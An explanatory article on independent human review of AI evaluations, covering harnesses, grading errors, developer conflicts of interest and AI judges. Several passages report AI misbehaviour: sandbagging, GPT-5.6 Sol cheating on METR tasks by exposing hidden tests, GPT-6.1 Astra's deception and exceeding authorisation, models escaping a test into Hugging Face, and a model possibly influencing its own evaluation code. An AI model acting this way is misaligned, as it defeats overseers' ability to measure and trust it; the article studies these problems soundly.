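# Independent human review of AI evaluation results

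## What does it mean to have a person check an AI evaluation?

Independent human review of AI evaluation results means that a person who did not run a test of an AI model, and who gains nothing from its result, examines the test and the conclusion others have drawn from it. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do, with a rule for scoring it. The companies that build the most capable models, such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, usually run these tests first. They want to know, for example, whether a model could deceive the people who supervise it, break into computer networks or help someone make a biological weapon, and the results influence whether they release it.

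People use "third-party" loosely to describe a check by an outsider. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, use it for an assessment by people outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system. Taken literally, that would include a colleague from another department. They want outsiders in order to limit conflicts of interest, meaning ties of money, career or loyalty that could sway someone's judgement. They also borrow accounting's distinction between audit and assurance. An audit checks a system's outcomes, mostly after its release, for failures to meet a rule, while assurance also covers the process of building the system and aims to improve it. Other writers use "audit" for both, so the label doesn't reliably show what the checker did.

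### One evaluation, from question to decision

Suppose a developer (the company that builds the model) wants to know whether its new model could break into a computer network without expert help. Nobody can test this directly, so the developer's staff choose 40 practice machines as substitute tasks. Each machine has a deliberate weakness with a secret string of characters hidden behind it. Security specialists call this kind of exercise "capture the flag". Each task has fixed inputs and a fixed criterion for success, which here is recovering the string.

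A language model on its own only produces text. To act during a test, it needs a harness, which is software that passes its commands to a real machine, returns the results and limits the number of steps. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the agent harness, which lets the model act, from the evaluation harness, which assigns the tasks, records each step and adds up the results. Any score reflects the model and the agent harness together, so a poor harness can make a capable model score badly. Elicitation is testers' effort to avoid this by improving the tools, instructions or step limit until the model shows its full ability.

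The model makes five attempts at each task because its output varies from run to run, so the developer ends up with 200 transcripts. A transcript is the full record of one attempt. Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, describe it in *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* as a log of the task instruction, the model's commentary and reasoning, its tool calls and what the tools return. The reasoning text that a model writes before it answers or acts is called the chain of thought.

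A grader, which may be a program, another AI model or a person, then decides which attempts passed. A program is cheap and consistent but may reject a correct answer in an unexpected form. An AI grader handles open-ended answers better, but Anthropic advises calibrating it closely against human experts, who are the slowest and most expensive graders. In the invented case, a program searches for the secret string and finds it in 90 of the 200 attempts, so the score is 45%.

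Even that figure reflects a choice, because the developer could have counted a task as solved if any one of several attempts succeeded, or only if all of them did. For an agent that succeeds 75% of the time, the chance of passing all three of three attempts is 0.75³, or about 42%, while the chance of passing at least one is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%. A company selling a customer-service agent cares about the 42%, but for a break-in the 98% is probably the better guide, since an attacker can keep trying.

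The developer then compares the score with a threshold, a level of ability or risk at which it has said it will add safeguards or hold back. Suppose the threshold is 50% and the model scores below it. The developer reports this in the system card, the document it publishes with a model to describe its tests, and releases the model with no extra safeguards. If the score had been above 50%, the developer would have added safeguards, tested whether they worked and judged whether the remaining risk was acceptable. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes these steps as part of the safety frameworks that large developers have adopted. Real decisions also rest on more than one test. A risk report sets out in writing the developer's whole argument, with its evidence, about how much danger its models pose.

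### Who knows what

The developer knows by far the most about an evaluation, while the public knows only what is in the system card. The developer's staff have seen every transcript, the earlier checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training), the tests they ran but left out of the system card, and the settings that raised or lowered the score.

An independent reviewer sees more than the public but less than the developer, and how much more depends on what the developer shares. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) provides an example. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous autonomous abilities. Part of Anthropic's case was that its Claude Opus 4 model did not differ dramatically from an earlier one, and this claim depended on Anthropic's estimate of the increase in effective computation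 used to train it. METR saw the estimate and some account of the method, but could not directly verify it. Readers of the public version learned only that Anthropic had shared such an estimate with METR, because the figure was redacted, meaning it was removed as confidential. An embedded evaluator, who works inside the developer's offices or systems for a time, can get closer to seeing what the developer sees.

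An oversight body, which can be a board, a board committee, a trust or a regulator, also relies on evaluation results without producing them. It may have the power to demand more than the public gets, but its members will not read 200 transcripts, so they need somebody else to read them.

### Four depths of checking

"An outsider checked it" can describe quite different amounts of work. In the invented case, a reviewer could do any of four things, and each would catch different mistakes.

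The lightest form of review is to read the developer's report. The reviewer takes the reported 45% as given and checks whether the developer's conclusion follows from it. The exercises might measure only skill at puzzles, not the ability to attack a real network. The developer might also have treated a lack of evidence of danger as evidence that there is none, or picked the favourable results and dismissed the rest. The Frontier Model Forum lists faults of this kind among those that reviewers find. The reviewer needs documents, expertise and preferably a chance to question the staff, but not access to the model. However, the reviewer cannot tell from the report whether the 45% is wrong.

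The reviewer needs the transcripts to re-score the attempts. Suppose that in 14 of the attempts marked as failures, the model recovered the string but added a stray space, so the program rejected it. The corrected count is 104 out of 200, or 52%, which puts the model over the threshold. Errors like this are common enough that Anthropic says its staff "do not take eval scores at face value" until someone has read some transcripts. Its model Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which an AI agent has to reproduce the results of published research. A researcher at the company then found that the grader rejected "96.12" where it expected "96.124991…", that some task descriptions were ambiguous, and that some tasks involved chance and could not be reproduced exactly. After Anthropic fixed these faults and moved to a less restrictive harness, the score was 95%.

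Part of the 53-point jump on CORE-Bench came from the new harness, and Anthropic does not say how much. Re-scoring the old transcripts could not have recovered that part, because a transcript only records what the model did with the tools it had. The faults in CORE-Bench made the model look less able than it was. Errors in that direction are more worrying in a test for dangerous abilities, because they make the model appear safer than it is. Anthropic saw the opposite in other tests, where Claude gained an unfair advantage on some tasks by looking through files left over from earlier attempts.

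The reviewer has to re-run the test to find faults in how the developer ran it. The two results can differ by chance. If every attempt had the same independent 45% chance of success, a score from 200 attempts would have a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, so a second run could easily come out at 41% or 49%. A repeat is therefore little help in deciding whether a score three points below a threshold is really below it, unless the reviewer adds more attempts. The Frontier Model Forum reports that replication often exposes errors in the original set-up, or a surprising sensitivity to small changes of wording that the first team never tried. Replication may also require a nearly identical version of the model and complete documentation, from the exact prompts to the scoring rules, which the Forum concedes is often difficult to arrange. A faithful re-run also uses the developer's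 40 tasks, so if those were the wrong tasks, it will repeat the mistake, which an attentive reader of the report might have noticed.

In the deepest kind of check, the reviewer does the whole assessment instead of starting from the developer's. The reviewer decides what the danger is, chooses or builds the tasks and the harness, gathers other evidence and reaches a conclusion that may be entirely different from the developer's. When METR published its 2025 review, in which it criticised evidence and arguments that Anthropic had set out, it said this differed from a holistic third-party assessment, where the outsider builds the case for risk or safety independently. METR's web page *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* also has separate lists for its own risk assessments, its reviews of developers' assessments and its evaluations of single models.

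METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is a holistic assessment of whether AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR sorted the evidence under means, motive and opportunity, drawing on its own tests, public documents and what the companies told it. It concluded that the agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but lacked the means to make them highly robust. Even an outsider who writes an assessment from scratch can depend on the developer for most of the facts. Here, the four companies supplied the models, the raw chains of thought and much of the information about how they monitor their agents. Any of them could also have withdrawn without public notice before approving the use of its non-public material.

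### The developers' own classification

The Frontier Model Forum sorts outside assessments by purpose into confirmation, robustness, and supplementation. Confirmation examines the developer's own work. It covers re-running tests, checking whether the methods measure what they should, and reviewing the reasoning from results to decision. Robustness means testing the same safety claim with different methods, either by running the assessor's own evaluations or by attacking the model's safeguards as a malicious user would. Supplementation adds expertise or staff that the developer lacks, such as biosecurity specialists who design a test.

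Reading the report and re-running the test both come under confirmation, and an independent assessment comes under robustness. Re-scoring has no heading of its own, though a review of methods could include it. Unlike confirmation and robustness, supplementation need not be a check. The Forum says it is less about evaluating claims than about designing assessments or adding capacity. A biologist who designs the developer's test has helped produce the result, so someone else would have to review it.

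*Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a similar mixture of independent evaluations, reviews of method, and "probing" by subject-matter experts. In the probing, specialists tried their own biological scenarios on a version of the model that refuses no request, then scored how much help it gave. OpenAI used reviews of method partly because few outside groups have the equipment to repeat some of its tests. For example, before OpenAI released the weights of its gpt-oss model for anyone to download, its staff retrained the model to be as dangerous as they could make it, to see how far a malicious user might get. OpenAI gave reviewers the records of these tests and asked for recommendations. It changed the procedure in response to some of them and explained why it did not adopt others.

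The Forum is a body of developers. Its *Our mission* page states that member firms fund it through fees and that a board of their representatives oversees it. Its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists board members from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The three functions are still a sensible way to sort the work, but the developers' control of the Forum matters when judging its advice about when to use them. The Forum suggests that targeted confirmation may be enough for a model far from any critical threshold, and that a model near or past one might benefit from robustness testing too. But the developer's own evaluation ordinarily determines how far away the threshold appears to be, so a developer whose test understated the model's ability would also order the lighter check under this rule.

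### What a check cannot establish

Suppose the reviewer in the invented case re-scores the transcripts, re-runs the test and agrees with the developer at every point. The reviewer has then confirmed that the evidence supports the stated conclusion that the model scored below 50% on these tasks with this harness. This does not certify the model as safe, because the developer chose the 50% threshold, and confirming the score does not show that the threshold is right. The test also does not cover every danger. When METR agreed with Anthropic in 2025 that the risk of catastrophic sabotage from Claude Opus 4 was low, its agreement did not cover whether the model could help a novice produce a biological weapon, which was outside the scope of Anthropic's report.

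Good results can also be misleading, because a model may underperform on purpose when it detects a test, which is known as sandbagging. METR (2026) wrote in its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that it might become more worried if future models showed far fewer signs of misconduct, since they could have learned to evade detection. It added that nobody can settle this with a traditional test before release, because doing so requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

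The same limit applies to an unfavourable review. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development was very low. METR (2026) judged in its original review that Anthropic's report did not adequately support that conclusion. The risk may still have been very low.

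## How can a developer's stake change a test result?

A developer gains from high scores on some tests and from low scores on others. High scores in mathematics, programming or office work help sell a model. Forlini writes in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* (2026) that a company at the top of the public rankings can win customers and may find it easier to hire engineers and researchers. Investors matter too, and according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing for expected stock-market listings in August 2026.

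A developer loses time and money when its model scores high on a test of dangerous capabilities. In early August 2026, OpenAI ran its own tests on the unreleased GPT-6 Astra and could not rule out that the model had "critical" cyber capabilities. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company then expanded its safety testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements.

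A high score on a dangerous ability can help sales but hinder release. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, advertises a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Skill of this kind also put Astra over OpenAI's Critical threshold, and the version on general release refuses to write such attacks. A developer therefore does not always want a low score on a dangerous ability. For misbehaviour, such as making false claims to users, a low rate both helps sales and clears the way for release.

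### Where judgement enters

A developer's stake can change a result without anyone making up a number, because an evaluation involves many decisions with more than one defensible answer. The first is which test to use. OpenAI was concerned that Astra might have met ExploitBench's older flaws during training, so its staff built a second version from flaws of the previous three months. Astra scored 100% on the original and 39% on the new version, and OpenAI published both scores. The gap does not measure how much the model had memorised, because the newer flaws may simply be harder. A marketing team would prefer to report the higher score, while a team hoping to stay under a threshold would prefer the lower one.

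Whoever runs a test also has to decide how much effort to put into it. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gives an example from AISI's tests of attacks on simulated networks. When AISI raised the model's budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the largest budget. A developer that stops at 10 million tokens saves money and correctly measures what the model does with that budget, but it understates the danger if it presents the result as the limit of the model's ability.

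Refusals raise a similar problem. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, so a model may refuse some of the tasks in a test of dangerous capabilities. If the developer counts each refusal as a failure, the score falls, even though an attacker who got around the training might still get the model's help.

Leaving out faulty runs can matter just as much. In the invented break-in test, the model succeeded in 90 of 200 attempts, or 45%, against a threshold of 50%. Suppose the practice machine had crashed during 20 of the failed attempts. Without those, the score is 90 out of 180, or 50%. Leaving them out seems fairer, since the model did not cause the crashes, but someone has to look for crashes first, and a team that is happy with 45% has little reason to.

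A developer's stake can also affect how it interprets a threshold, because developers define many thresholds in words instead of numbers. OpenAI acted in August when it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. A developer that waited for positive proof could have reported from the same tests that the model had not reached it. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 relied partly on staff opinions. The blog Tech Trenches, which is sceptical of launch claims, reports that after "follow-up clarification" none of 16 technical employees thought the model more likely than not to become a drop-in entry-level researcher within three months. Following up can clear up a misunderstanding, but it would bias the tally if the company followed up only with those who had given the inconvenient answer.

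### One model, two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games designed by the ARC Prize Foundation. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol officially scored 7.8%. Two OpenAI staff members write in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the low score puzzled them because Sol had solved long-standing problems in mathematics.

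They examined some of Sol's attempts and found two causes in ARC Prize's harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each action, so Sol had to work out the game again. It also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI's staff built a version that kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, a method they call compaction. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

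When Astra came out in September, ARC Prize tested it with two harnesses. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% with the standard harness, where the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The best score was 99.9% with a "Provider Adapter" harness, which uses OpenAI's own context management. The harness mattered more than the reasoning setting. Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter at the lowest setting, "none", and 62.7% with the standard harness at the highest. The 99.9% run was also cheaper, at about $19,000 against $26,000 for the 62.7% run.

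ARC Prize uses the standard harness to show how models compare under the same minimal conditions, and the adapter to show how well a model does with the features its maker designed for it. OpenAI has a reasonable case for the adapter, since its customers can use those features. The comparison with other models is harder to defend. OpenAI's launch table put Astra's 99.9% beside 7.8% for Sol and 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, with a footnote explaining that Astra had run with OpenAI's harness. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Sol's figure came from the standard harness, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7% on that harness. That is still a very large improvement. TNW admits that its own launch coverage printed the mismatched pair. It also reports that Opus 5 cleared every level with a harness built by Nvidia, so the 70-point gap between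 Astra and Opus 5 in OpenAI's table is poor evidence about the models themselves.

Although ARC-AGI-3 is not a test of danger, suppose a developer had promised extra safeguards for any model that scored above 80% on it. The developer could have run the standard harness, truthfully reported 62.7% and released Astra without the safeguards. Harness settings also affect real tests of danger. OpenAI reports in its playbook that GPT-5.5 did better in simulated network attacks with compaction switched on. The company calls avoidable under-elicitation a measurement failure, and it asks outside evaluators of its models' capabilities to run at least a baseline test through Codex, its software for programming agents.

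### Three ways to count cheating

In June 2026, METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's "50% time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that a model is expected to complete half the time. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test, or using a strategy the task forbids, to get a better score. On one task, Sol put code in its intermediate submissions that exposed the hidden tests. On another, it extracted source code that gave the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon under three rules.

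| Treatment of attempts with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

Each rule has some merit. Counting the attempts as failures shows what Sol achieves without cheating, but it might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it had not found a shortcut. Counting them as successes credits Sol with work it did not do, although skill at finding holes in its environment is itself relevant to danger. Leaving them out is less neutral than it sounds, because it left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks. This missing data is why the upper limit reaches 11,400 hours, which is more than five years of full-time work.

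METR did not build Sol and published all three figures, so this is not a case of bias, but the figures show how much somebody with a stake could change the result through one rule. A developer could cite 270 hours to advertise its model, or 11.3 if it was worried about a threshold. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* puts the lower figure roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and below its Claude Mythos. The same problem arose on a smaller scale with an earlier model, GPT-5.4, whose estimated horizon fell from about 13 hours to about 6 after human reviewers found that some of its successes came from exploiting the tests.

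METR did not consider any of Sol's three figures robust. It still judged that the model was below OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, based on the long-term trend in AI abilities and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared.

### The best of ten

Selection can shift a score even when every measurement is sound. Suppose a developer has ten variants of a model, such as different checkpoints or wordings of the instructions. Each has a true score of 50%, meaning it would answer half of an endless supply of similar questions correctly. The developer tests each variant on 200 questions. The standard error is about 3.5 percentage points, as in the break-in test, from √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 200).

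Suppose a developer tests ten equally able variants of a model on 200 questions, and each variant's true score is 50%. The highest of ten independent results is, on average, about 1.54 standard errors above the true value, so the highest-scoring variant should get about 55.4% and the lowest about 44.6%. If the developer reports the highest score on a test used to market the model and the lowest on a test of danger, the two scores should differ by almost 11 points even though the variants are equally able. Both scores are real results, but if the developer retested the highest-scoring variant on 200 new questions, it should expect 50%.

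Longer tests reduce the effect. With 2,000 questions, the best of ten variants would score about 51.7%. Variants that answer the same questions also tend to do well or badly together, which narrows the spread of scores, while real variants differ in ability, which widens it. Trying ten variants and selling the best one is fine, but its winning score should not be treated as a fair estimate of what it can do.

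In its launch announcement, OpenAI describes its scores as the "maximum at any effort". Reporting the maximum made little difference for Astra on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize tested it with the adapter at six levels of reasoning effort, and the scores ranged from 96.7% to 99.9%, with an average of 98.3%. The maximum came from the third-highest level. The highest level scored 98.6%, the same figure Forlini found in the draft OpenAI had sent to journalists before the launch. In a test of danger, the maximum is usually the better figure to report, as it was for repeated break-in attempts.

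Forlini also compared archived copies of the announcement and found that OpenAI had changed several scores after publishing it. Astra's rate of hallucinations, or false statements, went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%. The score OpenAI gave for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on a set of very hard math problems went from 87.8% to 78%, then to 83%. OpenAI said most evaluations vary by a few points with the checkpoint, the harness and the run, and it had made the changes to give its best estimates. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Forlini that a company can re-run tests under different conditions very quickly and that doing so helps its marketing. They added that the system card does not even give the number of questions in the hallucination test. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads evaluation research at Snorkel AI, was not surprised by late changes, but he wants companies to say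 what they changed in the assessment.

Forlini's list looks more mixed than the pattern TNW sees, which mostly favours Astra. OpenAI also raised the scores of two Anthropic models on a health test. It doubled Sol's score on the newer version of ExploitBench, which made Astra's lead look smaller. Without the run records, an outsider cannot tell whether a new figure corrects an error or comes from picking the better of two results.

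### Bias that people don't notice

Financial auditors face a similar conflict because the companies they audit are also their clients. After a series of American financial scandals, *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) proposed moral seduction theory to explain why professionals are often unaware of how far a conflict of interest has compromised them. A likely mechanism is that people look harder for flaws in arguments against the conclusion they want than in arguments for it. OpenAI's staff, for example, examined Sol's attempts at the puzzle games because the score seemed too low, and they found a real fault. A surprisingly low score on a test of danger deserves the same search, but staff may be less likely to make it because nobody at the company would be disappointed by the score.

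*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) compared what people with conflicting interests said in public with what they judged in private. Affiliation with an interested party influenced their private judgements too, even where participants had clear incentives to be objective, which suggests they were not slanting their answers only to please somebody. The researchers concluded that the participants believed their own biased assessments. If AI testers behave the same way, hiring honest people and rewarding accuracy will not be enough to remove the bias.

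Even accounting researchers disagreed about how much reform this justifies. A critic named Nelson argued for trusting the profession and collecting more data before changing the system. *Reports of solving the conflicts of interest in auditing are highly exaggerated* (Bazerman, Moore and colleagues, 2006) replied that doing nothing was riskier. That argument is about which mistake would do more harm, and it can be right even if nobody knows how large the bias is in ordinary audits.

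In medicine, Lundh and colleagues updated a Cochrane review in 2017 of papers that compared drug and device studies by funding source. Manufacturer-funded studies reported favourable results and conclusions more often, and standard checks of the studies' methods did not explain the difference. A sponsor can get a favourable result from a well-run trial by comparing its drug with a weak treatment, much as an AI developer can choose a benchmark that suits its model. Some of the difference may not be bias, because companies may prefer to fund trials of products they already expect to work.

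None of this work studied people who test AI models, so it applies to them only by analogy. They may well have closer ties to the developer than auditors have to their clients, since many are the developer's employees and some may own its shares.

Evaluators can also be biased without a motive. Bansal and Maini (2024), in *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, were concerned about companies that sell training data to AI developers and also rank the developers' models. They simulated two such companies, one staffed by GPT-4o and the other by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each wrote answers to 10,000 instructions, and the researchers trained a copy of the same small model on each set. GPT-4o and Claude then each judged the two copies on 805 new questions. The copy trained on GPT-4o's answers won 50.7% of the comparisons when GPT-4o was the judge, but only 39.1% when Claude was. Neither judge had anything to gain,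 and each probably preferred the style it had taught. This was one small simulation with AI models in place of people, but the same thing could happen at a developer where one team writes both the training examples and the marking rules.

*Independent Evaluations* (2024), part of the AI accountability report by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), warns that organisations may judge themselves more forgivingly than outsiders would. The agency also recognised that developers have better access to the relevant material, and that internal evaluations were then more mature than independent ones. A software trade group had told the agency that compulsory publication of internal assessments would make them less thorough. The group had an interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible, because a company that must publish whatever it finds has a reason to look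 less hard.

### When developers report bad news

Developers do publish results that hurt them. On 28 September 2026, a day before its annual developer conference, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The model had shown what OpenAI considered high levels of deception, according to Ray (2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that it fell short in staying within its authorisation and in telling users what work it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* reports that it did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations.

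OpenAI gave up a commercially valuable improvement when it paused the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, Jain describes a reduction in "model laziness", the tendency to put in less effort when a task gets difficult. The company had to weigh that persistence against the risk that the model would go beyond its instructions.

OpenAI published other unwelcome results that month. *Safety overview* (OpenAI, 2026) reported that the earlier GPT-6 Astra had reached the company's Critical level for cybersecurity. In the launch announcement, OpenAI acknowledged that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than Sol's, and the tables showed Fable 5.1 ahead of Astra, by 65.0% to 57.2%, on Humanity's Last Exam, a broad academic test. Later in September, OpenAI (2026) added a dated correction to Astra's system card because it had misconfigured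 some of the health evaluations.

These cases are good evidence that a company's own tests do not always give the answer it wants. Jain's phrase "didn't quite meet the bar" suggests that GPT-6.1 Astra missed narrowly. If so, the decision is more impressive, because a developer's stake can most easily influence a close call. However, press reports do not name the two safety evaluations or give their scores, so an outsider cannot tell how close the result was.

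OpenAI's interests had also changed over the summer. In July its models had escaped from a test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and another had accessed a database belonging to Australia's health system. After that, releasing a model known to exceed its instructions would also have carried a commercial risk. The decision may have been both responsible and in the company's interest, so it is weak evidence about what a developer does when safety and profit clearly conflict.

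OpenAI confirmed the cancellation only after the Wall Street Journal reported it. Outsiders can count the models a company publicly shelves and the bad scores it publishes, but not the tests it stopped early or the unfavorable runs it left out for a plausible reason. They therefore do not know how often the company decided a close call in its own favor.

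## Why should the checker be human when AI systems can grade tests?

The argument for a human checker is that somebody has to check the AI grader, since a single mistake in the marking rules can affect thousands of attempts. An AI grader may seem a better judge than a person because it owns no shares in the developer, has no career to protect and does not get tired. Developers already leave most grading to programs and AI models because people could not keep up. For one score in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic ran the model 25 times on a set of 500 programming problems, and nobody proposes that people mark all 12,500 attempts by hand.

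### How a program marks code

The 500 problems are called SWE-bench Verified, and OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how they are graded. Each problem comes from a fault that programmers once fixed in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the original description of the fault and the unrepaired code, and has to write its own repair. The grader then runs two sets of tests that the model has not seen. One set fails on the old code and should pass once the fault is fixed. The other checks that the rest of the software still works. The model gets credit only if its code passes every test in both sets.

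This method needs an answer that a computer can run or compare. For an essay, or advice on a laboratory procedure, developers often use an AI model as the judge. They give it the question and marking instructions, and ask it to mark an answer or pick the better of two. A practitioner's guide, *Understanding AI Benchmarks*, warns that such a judge may be biased and may give different verdicts on the same answer.

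### The faults in SWE-bench Verified

The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to February 2026. To find out whether the remaining failures were due to the models' limitations or flaws in the test, OpenAI selected 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers independently reviewed each problem, and another team checked every flaw they reported.

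OpenAI found that 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%) had faults that made them extremely difficult or impossible to solve. In 49 of them, the tests required the repair to be written in a particular way. One test required a function named "get_annotation", which the description never mentioned, so it failed working repairs that used any other name. In another 26, the tests checked for things that were not in the description. In one project, for example, the original programmers had fixed three bugs at once, and the tests covered all three although the description given to the model included only one. The remaining seven had other faults.

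The 59.4% applies only to problems that models often failed, so it is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. But 82 faulty problems are 16.4% of the full 500, so a model that solved everything else would score 83.6%, not far above the 80.9% record.

GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only" that the description did not explicitly mention. The model's chain of thought included information about the parameter from the project's later release notes. The tests would therefore fail a good programmer who had only the description, but pass a model that had memorized the published answer. A reader of the chain of thought can sometimes tell whether a model relied on memory or skill, which a program cannot determine from the finished code alone.

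OpenAI was not a neutral auditor, because it was retiring a test on which, by Anthropic's figures, a competitor led. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified and GPT-5.2 scored 80.0%. But OpenAI had created the benchmark, so it was admitting faults in its own work, and it published examples that any programmer can check. The faults also matter for safety because they make scores understate models' programming ability, which OpenAI tracks under the framework it uses to decide on safeguards.

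The audit also shows that human reviewers can miss faults. OpenAI had created the "Verified" set in 2024 to remove faults of this kind. Three experts had independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems from an older benchmark, and OpenAI had kept 500. Those experts missed the faults that the engineers found in 2026. The second review used at least twice as many people per problem and had a list of failures to guide it. OpenAI then recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. According to NeuronFeed, OpenAI later found that about 30% of that benchmark's 731 public tasks were broken too.

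### When the judge is another model

AI judges make mistakes, and those mistakes can favour one side. In a simulation by Bansal and Maini, each judge graded the copy it had taught more leniently. Even an AI judge that usually agrees with human experts can still make a serious error.

Suppose that an AI judge, instead of a program, grades the 200 attempts in the invented break-in test. The tested model succeeds in 104 of them, or 52%, which is above the 50% threshold. The judge wrongly rejects 10 of the successes and wrongly accepts 3 of the 96 failures. Although it agrees with a perfect expert on 187 of the 200 attempts, or 93.5%, it reports only 97 successes, or 48.5%, which puts the model below the threshold. Running more attempts would not help, because a judge with the same error rates would still report about 48.5% on 20,000 attempts. The reported success rate depends on how many errors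 the judge makes in each direction, which the agreement rate does not show.

The problem is worse if a developer's own model does the judging. The developer has trained the judge to prefer certain answers, and has probably trained the model under test in a similar way. If both models were trained to treat evasive answers as polite, the judge may fail to flag the evasion, even if nobody at the developer intended this. The developer also chooses the judge and writes its instructions, and the developer's interests can influence both choices.

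### How much of Claude's work Claude says it leads

Anthropic used its own models as judges when it tried to measure how much of its research they do. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the measurement as a way for the public to see how far AI is building the next version of itself. The measure, called the R&D Automation Index, uses the research group Epoch AI's scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3, an AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it does most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude had reached AL4 for 26% of the work by August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

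*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes how Anthropic measured Claude's contribution to its internal AI research and development. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents of July 2026 and organised them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then studied how people and AI had done the tasks, and a separate Claude model rated Claude's level of contribution. The model that gathered the evidence therefore did not grade it, but both models were versions of Claude.

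More than 64% of the work was at AL3, just below the cutoff for the headline figure of 26%. The difference between "close direction" and "supervision" is a matter of judgement, and moving a tenth of the AL3 work above the cutoff would raise the headline figure by more than six points. It is unclear whether Anthropic would benefit more from a high figure, which would help advertise Claude to customers, or a low one, which would reassure people who worry about AI building its own successors. A generous grader would less easily explain the rise since February, provided the same grader rated both months, because it would have rated February's work generously too.

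Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work. Anthropic plans to have outside evaluators from several organisations work inside the company and monitor measurements like this one. They could take a few hundred of the 15,000 tasks, ask the staff who worked on them what Claude had done, and assign levels without seeing Claude's ratings. This would be manageable and would show how often Claude's ratings were too generous or too strict.

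### A model that helped repair its own tests

The system card for Claude Opus 4.6 says that Anthropic's staff relied heavily on the model, through the programming tool Claude Code, to "debug its own evaluation infrastructure". They also had it interpret results and repair faults when time was short. The company acknowledges that a misaligned model, meaning one with goals its developer did not intend, could use such work to influence the systems that measure it.

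Anthropic did not think this was a significant risk with Opus 4.6, because it believed its training methods were unlikely to produce a model with dangerous, coherent goals of its own and it had found no evidence of such goals in this model. The second reason is partly circular if the model had also worked on the tests used to look for those goals. The first reason isn't circular, but it is a general belief about training and not a finding about this model's repairs.

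A model can damage a test by accident. Its fix for a crash may also change which answers count as correct, in a way that is easy to miss, and a tired engineer may approve the change. Anthropic warns that teams short of time may accept code they don't fully understand. This is a good reason for a person who did not make the repairs to read them before anyone relies on the score. The AI policy analyst Peter Wildeford, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*, credited Anthropic with publishing so much detail but argued that transparency could not replace oversight. He called for independent evaluators with real authority.

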